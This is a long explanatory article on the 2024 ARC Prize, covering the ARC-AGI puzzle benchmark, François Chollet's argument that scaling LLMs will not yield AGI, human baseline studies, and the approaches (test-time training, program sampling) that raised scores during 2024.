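# The $1 million ARC Prize and Chollet's claim that scaling LLMs will not lead to AGI

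## What is ARC-AGI, and what did the ARC Prize offer?

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles for testing machine intelligence. François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the neural-network library Keras, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The name stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, and it was just ARC until 2024. Chollet defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns new skills as efficiently as a person does.

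On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a prize of over $1 million for solving the puzzles. They announced it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet also argued there that large language models (LLMs), neural networks like ChatGPT's that are trained to predict text, mostly memorise, and that making them bigger would not lead to AGI.

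Knoop put up the money because hardly anyone was trying to solve the benchmark. He had read Chollet's paper during the pandemic and set it aside. In January 2022, a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, startled him so much that he gave up running half of Zapier to do AI research. When he came back to ARC, he expected it to be nearly solved, like other well-known AI tests, but scores had barely moved in four years. Knoop told Patel that he then spent a year asking people in his network about ARC, and that very few knew it existed. Chollet's explanation was that researchers flock to a benchmark after a group makes a first breakthrough on it, and ARC had been too hard for that.

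In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition*, Greg Kamradt remembers Knoop calling ARC the most important unsolved problem in AI. Kamradt says the team modelled the contest on the Scroll Prize, which had paid people to decipher carbonised Roman scrolls. Chollet had run an earlier ARC contest in 2020, with about $20,000 in prizes.

### A puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle, or "task", has an average of 3.3 example pairs of grids, each made up of an input and its correct output. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver works out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then applies it to a new input.

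Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones. B is a blue cell, R a red one, and a dot is black.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Example 3

. . . .    . . . .     . . . .    . . R .     . R . .    . R . .
. B . . -> B B B B     . . . . -> . . R .     . . . . -> . R . .
. . . .    . . . .     . . R .    . . R .     . . . B    B R B B
. . . .    . . . .     . . . .    . . R .     . . . .    . R . .

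Test input             Correct answer

. B . . .              B B B R B
. . . . .              . . . R .
. . . R .              . . . R .
B . . . .              B B B R B
```

A coloured cell fills its row in the first example, but the red cell in the second fills its column, so the direction must depend on colour. The third example shows that the cell where two lines cross is red. The test grid is wider than the examples and contains two blue cells, so the solver has to apply the rule rather than copy an earlier answer.

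The solver must build the whole output grid, including choosing its height and width, and every cell has to match. An answer with all three lines in place but one crossing cell wrongly colored blue scores zero. In 2019 Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, to cover slight ambiguities and mistakes in filling in the cells, while the prize contest allowed two.

### Skill, intelligence and what the puzzles assume

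The puzzles grew out of Chollet's complaint that AI researchers mostly measure progress by testing skill, meaning performance at a particular task. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game from scratch, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not, because its programmers may have built in knowledge of the game. Chollet argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill without making the system better at handling something new.

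He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The paper gives this a mathematical form, using a theory that measures information by the length of computer programs. Leaving out its weighting terms, the formula takes each task that the system learns to a set level and averages the following ratio:

*generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from what practice prepared the system for. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it gained during practice. If two systems reach the same level at the same task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. Chollet offered this as a useful definition for research and did not claim it was the only correct one.

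An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, a much cruder measure than the formula. The weaknesses Chollet listed in the benchmark include the lack of any measure of generalization difficulty and the lack of evidence that a good score predicts usefulness at anything else. The benchmark instead accounts for efficiency through its design, which limits the solver's experience to about three examples of each rule. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of the same puzzles, describes the examples in a task as the experience and the inferred rule as the new skill.

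Chollet restricted the puzzles to "core knowledge" so that people and machines would rely on the same prior knowledge. The term comes from developmental psychology and refers to the basic assumptions about the world that people share from early childhood. In ARC these cover objects (they hold together, persist when hidden, and act on each other by touching), goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. The puzzles contain no language, arrows, or pictures of cats, because a solver would have had to learn what those mean.

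Whether the puzzles stay within these limits is less certain. Patel objected that some, such as those with lines that bounce off a wall, draw on patterns people know from arcade games. Chollet replied that bouncing belongs to basic physics and so counts as core knowledge. He also said that people acquire most core knowledge through experience in the first three or four years of life, whereas his paper had described it as innate. This loosens the idea and makes it harder to say how much training on similar material a machine may have before comparing it with people stops being fair.

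Novelty matters because developers who know the tasks in advance can solve them themselves and write the solutions into the program, or train a model on near-copies. Chollet kept some of the tasks secret and made most of them by hand, because entrants could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. But in the podcast he admitted that some tasks repeat each other and that others may resemble material online.

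### The hidden tasks and the 2024 rules

By the summer of 2024 there were four sets of tasks:

| Set | Size | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 easier tasks | Anyone | Practice and training |
| Public evaluation | 400 harder tasks | Anyone | Self-testing, public leaderboard |
| Semi-private | New in 2024 | Organisers, and companies whose models take the test | Checking leaderboard scores |
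| Private | 200, of which the contest used 100 | Organisers | Prize contest |

At launch, Knoop offered a $500,000 Grand Prize to the first team to solve 85% of the 100 private tasks. Another $100,000 would be awarded as progress prizes whether or not anyone reached 85%, half for the best scores and half for the best paper. Entries were due by 10 November. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the Grand Prize would roll over to 2025 if nobody reached 85%.

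The amounts went up during the year. In early August, Freethink still reported a Grand Prize of $500,000. By the autumn, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Knoop and Chollet had set up, was advertising $600,000 for the Grand Prize and $125,000 in progress prizes, with the extra $25,000 going to papers. It also listed $150,000 for a public leaderboard and $75,000 each for events and for improving the benchmark. The total was $1,025,000, so "over $1 million" described the whole programme, and no single winner could collect it all.

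Entries ran without internet access on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each could use one P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task. The P100 was an old model with roughly a tenth of the power of the chips then used for frontier AI. ARC Prize told entrants it had cut each team's daily submission limit from five to three to stop people tuning their programs to the hidden tasks by trial and error. To collect any money, a team had to publish its method and code. Both founders thought the big AI companies' growing secrecy was slowing research, and they said they would keep the prize open even if someone beat the benchmark privately.

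These rules excluded GPT-4 and similar models, which run only on their owners' servers. Offline entries could not reach those servers, and sending the private tasks to them would have exposed the tasks. Teams could use models with freely downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, if they ran within the hardware limit.

The limits were the most common complaint after launch. In an update the next day, ARC Prize (2024) defended them by appealing to Chollet's definition of intelligence, arguing that if efficiency did not count, a brute-force search through possible programs could pass for intelligence. That is a fair reason to have some limit, but it doesn't explain why the organisers chose these particular ones. They conceded that cost and Kaggle's constraints had also played a part.

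The prize contest excluded the most scaled-up models, even though Chollet's boldest claim was about scaling. During the launch episode, Patel said he wished there were a way to try the biggest models on the private tasks. The organisers responded by opening a trial version of a second leaderboard within a day.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes a leaderboard whose entrants could use any model, with internet access and no limit on computation, provided that a run cost no more than $10,000. There was no prize, but the organisers refunded up to $2,500 in model fees for a verified new record. Scores came from the public evaluation set, whose answers are on GitHub, which AI companies use for training data. The organisers therefore reran leading entries on the semi-private set to check whether they scored similarly.

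Programs often scored differently on the public and semi-private evaluation sets. For example, the program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. ARC Prize had intended the sets to be equally hard. The gap was evidence that they weren't, though ARC Prize could not tell whether the cause was the tasks themselves or solutions overfitted to public examples. ARC-AGI scores from this period are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set they came from.

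### How well people do

The prize's slogan was "Easy for humans, hard for AI", but little data supported the claim that it was easy for humans. Chollet told Patel that average people had scored about 85%, that any smart person should manage 90–95%, and that a five-year-old could get over half. He offered no data for the last two figures.

The 85% figure seems to come from *Fast and flexible* (2021), in which Johnson, Vong and colleagues gave 40 tasks from the easier training set to several people each and found an average accuracy of 83.8%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the figure was probably too high for the harder sets. Knoop had already admitted the mistake. In the update a day after launch, ARC Prize withdrew its statement that 85% was the human average on the public evaluation set and called the prize threshold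 "somewhat arbitrary".

A much larger study that September, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five random tasks, and about ten people tried each task.

| Average accuracy | Training set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
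| Two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The row for two attempts is the most comparable to the contest, and its average score on the harder set is 25 points below the Grand Prize threshold. Individual scores varied widely. A third of participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

These numbers have weaknesses too. About a quarter of the people on the evaluation set left before finishing, and the three-attempt average could be from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how their missing answers are filled in. Participants got $10 for taking part and at most $1 more for a correct solution, so they had little reason to struggle with a hard puzzle. LeGris and colleagues say the average describes what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate of pay, and is not a universal measure of human ability. As a measure of human ability, they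 prefer the finding that 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each task.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critical post about ARC's human baselines, reports that two people who tested the private tasks for the organisers scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. It notes that ARC Prize published nothing else about them. They were surely not typical. A program that scored 85% would probably do far better than the average crowd worker but worse than either of them.

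## What did Chollet and Knoop claim, and how good were the arguments?

Chollet told Patel that LLMs struggle with ARC because every puzzle is new and LLMs work mostly from memory. He described an LLM as an "interpolative memory", a very large mathematical curve fitted to the training data. Such a curve can fill the gaps between its training examples, but it can't go far beyond them. In Chollet's view, it stores small procedures as well as facts. Given a school maths problem, the model finds a stored procedure for that type of problem and runs it with the new numbers, which he called "program fetching". An ARC puzzle requires program synthesis, which means building a new procedure from pieces of old ones.

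If that is right, a bigger model has more procedures, so it can do more things and scores higher on benchmarks. But Chollet said a finite set of memorised reasoning patterns was enough to pass those benchmarks. He concluded that scaling makes models more skilful but not, in his sense of the word, more intelligent. He also argued that no stock of procedures could ever be complete, because the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on behaviour encoded in their genes, but he said people can't, because each day differs from every day that they or their ancestors have lived through.

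The world does change, but we can't infer from this how much change an LLM can cope with. Patel kept asking for a concrete case, such as when a boss would notice that an LLM had secretly taken a programmer's job. Chollet answered "Probably on the first day," but he never named a task in the job that would reveal the LLM, and at one point suggested sending it an ARC puzzle. He also accepted that memorisation could automate almost anything that stays the same, and said "potentially" when Patel asked whether that covered most jobs. His argument was therefore compatible with LLMs doing a huge amount of paid work.

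### The Caesar cipher

Apart from ARC, Chollet's easiest example to check was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Chollet said LLMs could manage shifts like 3 or 5, which are common online, but would fail at 9. A model that had learned the general method would do equally well at any shift.

There was already good evidence for Chollet's general point. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a test of GPT-4 and an older model on all 25 possible shifts. The models had noticeable success only at 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in online text. The shift of 5 that Chollet mentioned wasn't one of them.

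Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered straight away, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time. Its accuracy mostly fell as the shift grew, as you'd expect if it sometimes made mistakes while counting. Accuracy rose again between 20 and 25, apparently because GPT-4 could count a few letters forward instead of many letters back. It also spiked at 13, the most common shift. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was partly memorising and partly reasoning, with errors. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

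Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, happened to test a shift of 9, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked for only the answer, its accuracy on ordinary English fell from 64% at a shift of 3 to 4% at a shift of 9. When they let it answer freely, it wrote out the letters while decoding, and its accuracy was 100% at a shift of 3 and 68% at a shift of 9. It didn't write out the letters while encoding, and its accuracy was 64% and 0%. They used only 25 English texts, but these gaps are too large to be explained by the small sample.

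Reasoning models, which get extra training in working through long chains of thought, have since removed most of the difference. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared shifts of 13 and 12 on OpenAI's o1. The model did about equally well on both when the answers were likely strings of words, and worse at 12 when they weren't. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts, and OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98% of common words at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o got 80% with written steps, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 44%.

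So Chollet was roughly right about LLMs that answer without writing out steps. But he took their failures as proof that they had memorised only special cases, and the results with written steps suggest that some had learned a general method they couldn't carry out without writing out the steps.

### Program search guided by deep learning

Chollet proposed combining deep learning, the method behind LLMs, with discrete program search. A search program starts with a list of basic operations, such as filling a row or recolouring a cell, and tries combinations until one turns every example input into the right output. It can learn a rule from one or two examples, whereas deep learning needs a great many. But the number of combinations is a problem. Search programs for ARC typically had 100 to 200 operations, and even 100 allow 10 billion five-step sequences.

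People get around this by using intuition about where to look, and Chollet wanted neural networks to supply that intuition. Program search would still run the system. One network would suggest the most likely next operation, and another would judge whether a half-built program looked promising or the search should back up. In the puzzle with blue and red lines, a network that recognised lines would propose filling rows and columns early, and the search would then work out which colour goes with which direction. Networks could also provide common-sense knowledge and some of the building blocks.

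His evidence was that two different methods were scoring about equally well in June 2024. Jack Cole's team had reached about 34% on the hidden tasks with a small language model. The team had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, and its weights were updated on each new puzzle before it answered. Programs that used search and no deep learning were close behind. Chollet told Patel that these methods were at opposite ends of one scale, because Cole's model had millions of stored pieces but combined them only shallowly, while the search programs combined a few pieces at great depth. He expected the best results to come from methods between the two. That was a reasonable hunch, but nobody had yet built a hybrid that solved ARC, and the similar scores didn't show that a hybrid was the only way forward.

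### Patel's objections

Patel first wondered whether LLMs did badly because they had to read the grids as strings of numbers. Chollet replied that an LLM trained on some ARC tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids. This was a good answer, but he left open whether models trained on images would do better.

Chollet was less convincing about Gemini 1.5, a Google model that had translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after being given a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Patel saw this as learning something new. Chollet said he assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its training data, but offered no evidence of one. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), a later study of Kalamang, reports no evidence that LLMs made effective use of the book's grammatical explanations when translating.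 The models relied on the book's example sentences and their translations. This weakens Patel's example, because learning a language from examples is less impressive than learning it from rules, but it doesn't prove Chollet right, because the models still learned from the prompt.

Patel also argued that bigger models pick up more general ways of reasoning. Chollet replied "Absolutely", but still denied that this was intelligence. He said GPT-4 generalised no better than its predecessors, then accepted a minute later that bigger models learn from less data because they have more reusable pieces to build on. That concession is hard to reconcile with his denial, because he defines intelligence as efficient learning. He could have replied that the extra pieces count as prior knowledge, which lowers a system's score in his formula, but he didn't make that argument on the podcast.

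Much of the rest of the argument was about what "memorisation" means. Patel read out a question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the best models scored about 95%, and said a model had to reason to combine the fractions in it. Chollet called GSM8K a memorisation benchmark, by which he meant that models had memorised methods for solving the problems rather than the answers. Patel later pointed out that the company Scale had written new questions of the same kind, and the best models did just as well on those. That is evidence against memorised answers, but not against Chollet's claim.

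By that standard, people memorise too. When Patel said people need years of drills to learn maths, Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory, and said that what people learn in school is mostly memorisation. Patel objected that nobody would say a child who could solve any algebra problem had "memorised algebra". That objection seems right. If memorising includes learning a general method and applying it to new cases, then saying that LLMs memorise doesn't show that they fall short of people. Chollet had to show that LLMs couldn't put together new methods, and his main evidence for that was ARC and the cipher.

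Chollet was willing to let much of his case depend on ARC. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of an LLM might already be doing program synthesis, Chollet answered, "Possibly. Why not?" But he said that LLMs should then be able to solve ARC, because the solution to any ARC task is a very simple Python program. Patel conceded that this was a fair point. The argument also meant that high ARC scores from LLMs would count against Chollet.

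Patel's most important objection was that supporters of scaling didn't think size was enough either. His friends in AI expected developers to add "System 2", the psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking. Developers would use reinforcement learning to reward lines of reasoning that led to correct answers, and test-time compute to let the model do more computation while answering. His friends thought this would be fairly easy to add to a large LLM within a couple of years. Chollet disagreed, saying of the missing part, "It is everything." He argued that scaling up the memory was easy, but that the field had almost nothing for System 2.

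So the two sides agreed that bigger LLMs alone wouldn't become AGI, but disagreed about how hard it would be to add what was missing. Chollet called that an empirical question. His opponents soon had the stronger case on timing, because three months later OpenAI released o1, an LLM it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

### Responses on the forums

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, one commenter agreed that LLMs lacked something but thought there might be several fairly easy ways to add it, which people were probably already working on. Another comment was that ARC would "fall soon", because scores in maths and programming had been rising fast.

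In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS (2024) agreed with Chollet on most points. JWS thought Patel was judging intelligence by what a system produces and Chollet by how it produces it, which helps explain why they kept returning to the same disagreement. Patel had asked why ARC would be different from other benchmarks, which models had failed at first and then almost completely solved. JWS answered that high scores on other benchmarks alongside low scores on ARC suggested that the other benchmarks weren't measuring progress towards AGI. That was a sensible reading in June 2024, but a sceptic could use the same argument to dismiss ARC once models did well on it.

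JWS also argued that if Chollet was right, AI safety work was less valuable than its supporters believed, because nobody would know what AGI would look like. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he too expected LLMs to plateau, but that this was no reason to stop preparing. He compared AGI to dangerous aliens who are almost certainly on their way. If a scientist turns out to have mistaken some meteors for their ships, people no longer know when the aliens will arrive, but they still have to prepare. JWS doubted that there was good evidence of any aliens at all.

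### What would have changed Chollet's mind

People often remember Chollet as saying that LLMs could never solve ARC. The original title of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024) included the phrase "LLMs won't lead to AGI", and Freethink called LLMs a "dead end" in its headline. The podcast later replaced the episode's title with the one about simple puzzles.

Chollet himself was more careful. Asked whether the biggest model would reach 80% within a year, he was "pretty skeptical", but added that it might happen. When Patel asked whether a model that did so would put us on track for AGI, he answered "Quite possibly, yes." He also expected a winning system to make some use of LLMs. He firmly claimed that continuing to scale deep learning would bring further gains but would not lead to AGI.

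Chollet gave Patel two conditions for changing his mind about LLMs. The general one was a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. For ARC, he wanted an LLM-type model to score 80% without training on material designed to anticipate the test. If a developer generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles, a model trained on them could score highly just because they overlapped with the test, and Chollet would count that as cheating. He would allow a model to write and run code and to do some practice on ARC-like tasks.

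He said a model surely didn't need tens of millions of practice tasks, but he didn't say how many would be too many, so any future high score could easily be disputed. He also said a system that solved ARC using only core knowledge would probably be a huge milestone, but not necessarily AGI.

The 80% forecast was the first to be tested. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5%, and Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2024). His wording was close to that of his general condition, although o3 was only one model, not a critical mass.

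Knoop didn't expect anyone to reach 85% in 2024 and thought ARC would take years to solve. He said that he would raise the prize if ARC lasted three months, and that each month it went unsolved would strengthen the case that AI needed new ideas.

Chollet's other dated prediction, which can't be checked until June 2029, was that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024. He made it when Patel asked him to imagine a world where AI had automated remote programming jobs. He said that if LLMs could write software for new problems, companies wouldn't need engineers any more. The prediction is a poor test of his theory, because the number of engineers also depends on how much software people want. That number could grow even if LLMs became very good at new problems, or shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

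### Did OpenAI set back progress?

Knoop told Patel that secrecy was making new ideas less likely. He said AI labs had stopped explaining their work, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's Gemini paper as examples. Chollet, a Google employee, blamed OpenAI. "OpenAI basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years," he said, "probably like 5-10 years."

Chollet's two reasons were that OpenAI had "caused this complete closing down of frontier research publishing" and that it had set off a wave of hype, so that "LLMs have sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought research had moved faster in 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

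The complaint about publishing was largely fair. Knoop exaggerated when he said the GPT-4 paper had no technical detail, since Patel went on to describe its graph of how success on coding problems improved with scale. But the leading labs were keeping important methods secret, and they continued to do so. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1 that autumn, OpenAI hadn't published exactly how it worked and hid its chain of thought from users.

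"Complete" was too strong, though. Meta kept releasing models that anyone could download, and researchers outside the big labs published a great deal about reasoning models, including the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Some of this open research went into guessing at things OpenAI already knew. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes methods that might lie behind o1, qualified with words like "potentially" and "likely". It's also unclear that OpenAI did this "single-handedly", as Chollet put it, since Google had itself decided to hold back details.

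Chollet's complaint that LLMs were taking all the research effort is harder to judge, because he offered no measure of how fast AI had progressed in 2015 or of what researchers would have worked on without ChatGPT. The excitement about LLMs also brought in people and money, including Knoop and his prize. Since Chollet expected the solution to ARC to use LLMs, at least some of the work on them was useful to his own research.

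Nobody can measure the 5 to 10 year delay that Chollet attributed to OpenAI, because that would require knowing when AGI will arrive and when it would have arrived without OpenAI. In his comments on JWS's post, Byrnes cited a forecast by Chollet that AGI would come between 2038 and 2048, a range as wide as the longest delay Chollet claimed.

The remark still spread quickly. William Benzon endorsed it the same day in a blog post, *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024). He had already worried that the industry would commit too heavily to LLMs and then keep spending because it had spent so much. Benzinga reported the remark in *Google Engineer Says Sam Altman-Led OpenAI Set Back AI Research Progress*. The person who started the LessWrong discussion repeated the figure but said Chollet blamed "scaling maximalists" instead of OpenAI. The commenters there who disagreed with Chollet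 argued about System 2 and did not address the figure.

More than two years later, on 3 October 2026, TechRadar made the remark its quotation of the day. The headline of *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) gives the delay as "five to 10 years" and omits "probably".

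## How did scores rise from 5% to 87.5% within 2024?

In June 2024, ARC Prize tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, with very little prompting. It solved 5% of the semi-private tasks and 9% of the public evaluation tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 did about as badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14% and 21%, so the rise looks a little less dramatic if it starts from that month's best model. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December, also on the semi-private set, so the first and last figures are comparable. Many of the numbers in between come from other sets.

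### Jack Cole's small model

In June, Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, held the record with about 35% on the private tasks. Its model had 240 million parameters, the adjustable weights inside a neural network. Patel pointed out that the leading LLMs were about a thousand times bigger.

In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) explain how it worked. They started from LongT5, a language model that can handle long inputs, and wrote each grid as a string of digits, one per cell. They trained the model on a huge number of computer-generated puzzles, mixed with language and programming tasks. Programming helped more than language, which they attributed to the attention to detail that programming requires. The model wrote the answer grid directly. They also tried having it write programs, but that did worse in early trials.

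The important step was test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on each new puzzle before attempting it. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the software hides the output of one and has the model predict it from the other two, then uses the hidden output to correct the model. The software makes many more such exercises by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids and reordering the examples, and trains all the model's weights on them. The model then attempts the real test grid in several rotated and flipped versions. The software turns the answers back to the original orientation and submits the most common ones. Voting helps because there are many possible wrong grids, so wrong answers are less likely to match one another than correct ones.

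Cole and Osman measured how much each step added on the private tasks:

| Model | Neither step | Voting only | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, full training | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about a tenth of the training | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about a tenth of the training | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Chollet had told Patel that a model like this would get 1–2% without test-time training. His estimate was too low, but he was right that most of the score depended on that training. He also worried that the generated puzzles might overlap with the hidden ones. If overlap were the main explanation for the score, the base model should have solved far more than 5% before adapting to each puzzle. Cole and Osman call the generated puzzles indispensable for a high score, because they taught the model habits such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example.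 Size also mattered, since the large model beat the base one until test-time training was added, despite having much less practice. The large model never received the full training, so the table can't show how well a model with both size and practice would have scored.

Both sides of the argument could cite this result as support. Chollet called test-time training "effectively a form of program synthesis". Cole and Osman presented it as a success for ordinary deep learning and treated the training procedure as part of the solver.

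### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a much larger model without changing its weights. Patel had asked Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris about ARC while preparing for the interview, and Shlegeris thought LLMs could surely beat the record. By the time of the recording, he and Greenblatt had got about 25% on public tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus. On 17 June, after about six days of work in total, Greenblatt reported a much higher score in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). "SoTA" means "state of the art", the best result so far.

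Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and he kept those that worked on the examples. He gave GPT-4o every grid as both an image and text. The images helped little, because GPT-4o couldn't read the colours in grids larger than 12×12 and was poor even at 8×8. So when the input and output grids were the same size, he added descriptions that labelled cells like a spreadsheet (A7, B3) and listed the connected shapes of each colour. Some also listed the cells that changed. He wrote examples of careful step-by-step reasoning for GPT-4o to imitate, with separate sets for puzzles where the grid changed size and puzzles where it didn't. The whole prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write.

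GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and Greenblatt's software ran them all on the examples. In the puzzle with blue and red lines, a program that drew every line along a row would pass the first example and fail the second. If fewer than 32 programs passed every example, the software picked 12 that had failed, roughly those whose outputs had the fewest wrong cells. It showed GPT-4o what each had drawn and asked for corrections, about 3,000 in all. Finally, the software took the programs that passed every example, ran them on the test grid and submitted their three most common answers.

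Greenblatt developed the method on training tasks and 100 of the public evaluation tasks, then tested it on tasks he hadn't used. It solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks and 72% of 100 training tasks. With two guesses per task, as in the prize contest, it solved 48% and 70%. The standard error was about five percentage points.

A plain prompt with 1,024 programs per puzzle scored 25% on the evaluation tasks. The best prompt scored 30% with the same number of programs and 34% with twice as many. All 5,000 programs, from four versions of the prompt, scored 37%, and the corrections added the other 13 points, which surprised Greenblatt. Each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 points. He estimated that the full method would need around 2 million samples per puzzle to reach 70%.

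Greenblatt claimed a record by comparing his 50% with the previous best of 34%, but the 34% was on the private tasks. Commenters pointed out that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public evaluation tasks. Greenblatt agreed and said he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known.

ARC Prize then ran a smaller version, with 2,048 programs per puzzle. It solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks and 43% of the semi-private ones, enough for first place on the new public leaderboard. This was better evidence than the original 50%, because if GPT-4o had memorised the public answers, its score should have dropped on the semi-private tasks, which weren't online.

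Greenblatt spent around $40,000 on GPT-4o while developing the method, though he called his development process inefficient. The method used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work. He couldn't enter it for the prize because it used so much computation and because GPT-4o was a closed model.

### What did the result say about LLMs?

Greenblatt thought his result showed that at least one of three claims was false: that scoring 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of some 6,000 programs isn't itself learning, and that LLMs never learn anything while answering. He rejected the third. Six thousand random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have taken something useful from the examples in its prompt.

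That is a good argument against Chollet's remark that LLMs are "not actually learning anything" while answering, but it is weaker evidence of how well they learn. Greenblatt acknowledged that GPT-4o learned much less competently within a prompt than a person does, since otherwise he wouldn't have needed thousands of attempts.

He was bolder about scaling. He expected ARC to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale", and gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would do substantially better on it. He also thought it plausible that LLMs with suitable tools, trained with 100 to 10 billion times more effective computation, could massively speed up research and development. But he did not think ARC was a good way to track progress towards that, because a few days of work on prompts had raised the score a lot and might not make the model any better at more important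 tasks.

Chollet could treat the result as consistent with his view, since he had already accepted that a model could write and run code. In posts that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's article, he classed generating and checking programs as program synthesis, which put Greenblatt's method close to the hybrid Chollet had recommended on the podcast. He called an LLM that runs its programs through a code interpreter "neurosymbolic" (combining neural networks with explicit rules). Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python counted, the claim that neurosymbolic methods were necessary meant little. Another commenter answered that the claim could still be proved wrong if an LLM scored highly by reading the puzzles and writing out the answers itself.

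Some commenters thought Greenblatt had done the hard part, not GPT-4o. He answered that most of his work had gone into compensating for GPT-4o's poor vision and providing worked examples, and that nobody says engineers can't do engineering because they need schools and design software. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an engineer can apply that schooling to a new kind of problem, whereas Greenblatt's descriptions of grids were useful only for puzzles like these.

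Knoop had told Patel that a closed model scoring around 50% would probably persuade the organisers to allow more computation in the contest. Two weeks after the launch, in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he still defended the limit as a guard against brute force, adding that people solving a puzzle think of perhaps three to five possible rules and check them. Greenblatt complained that tight limits hide early warnings, because a method that can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour will probably cost far less within a few years. Both points are reasonable, and the public leaderboard partly addressed Greenblatt's.

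### The 2024 competition

Meanwhile, the record on the private tasks kept rising. ARC Prize announced a score of 39% on 21 June, a MindsAI score above 40% on 19 July and another record at the end of August. By the end of the competition, 1,430 teams had taken part and entrants had submitted 47 papers, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on a later version of the benchmark.

MindsAI finished with the highest score, which Cole and Osman give as 58%, using a version of their method with more optimisation and more training on ARC-like puzzles. The rules required teams to publish their code, and MindsAI didn't, so the top prize-eligible entry came from a team called the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and also used test-time training. In the 2020 contest, by contrast, a brute-force search program won with about 20%, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

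Nobody won the Grand Prize, because even the best score was 27 points short of 85%. In June, *AI #69*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, had cited a prediction market that put the chance of a winner by the end of the year at 23%.

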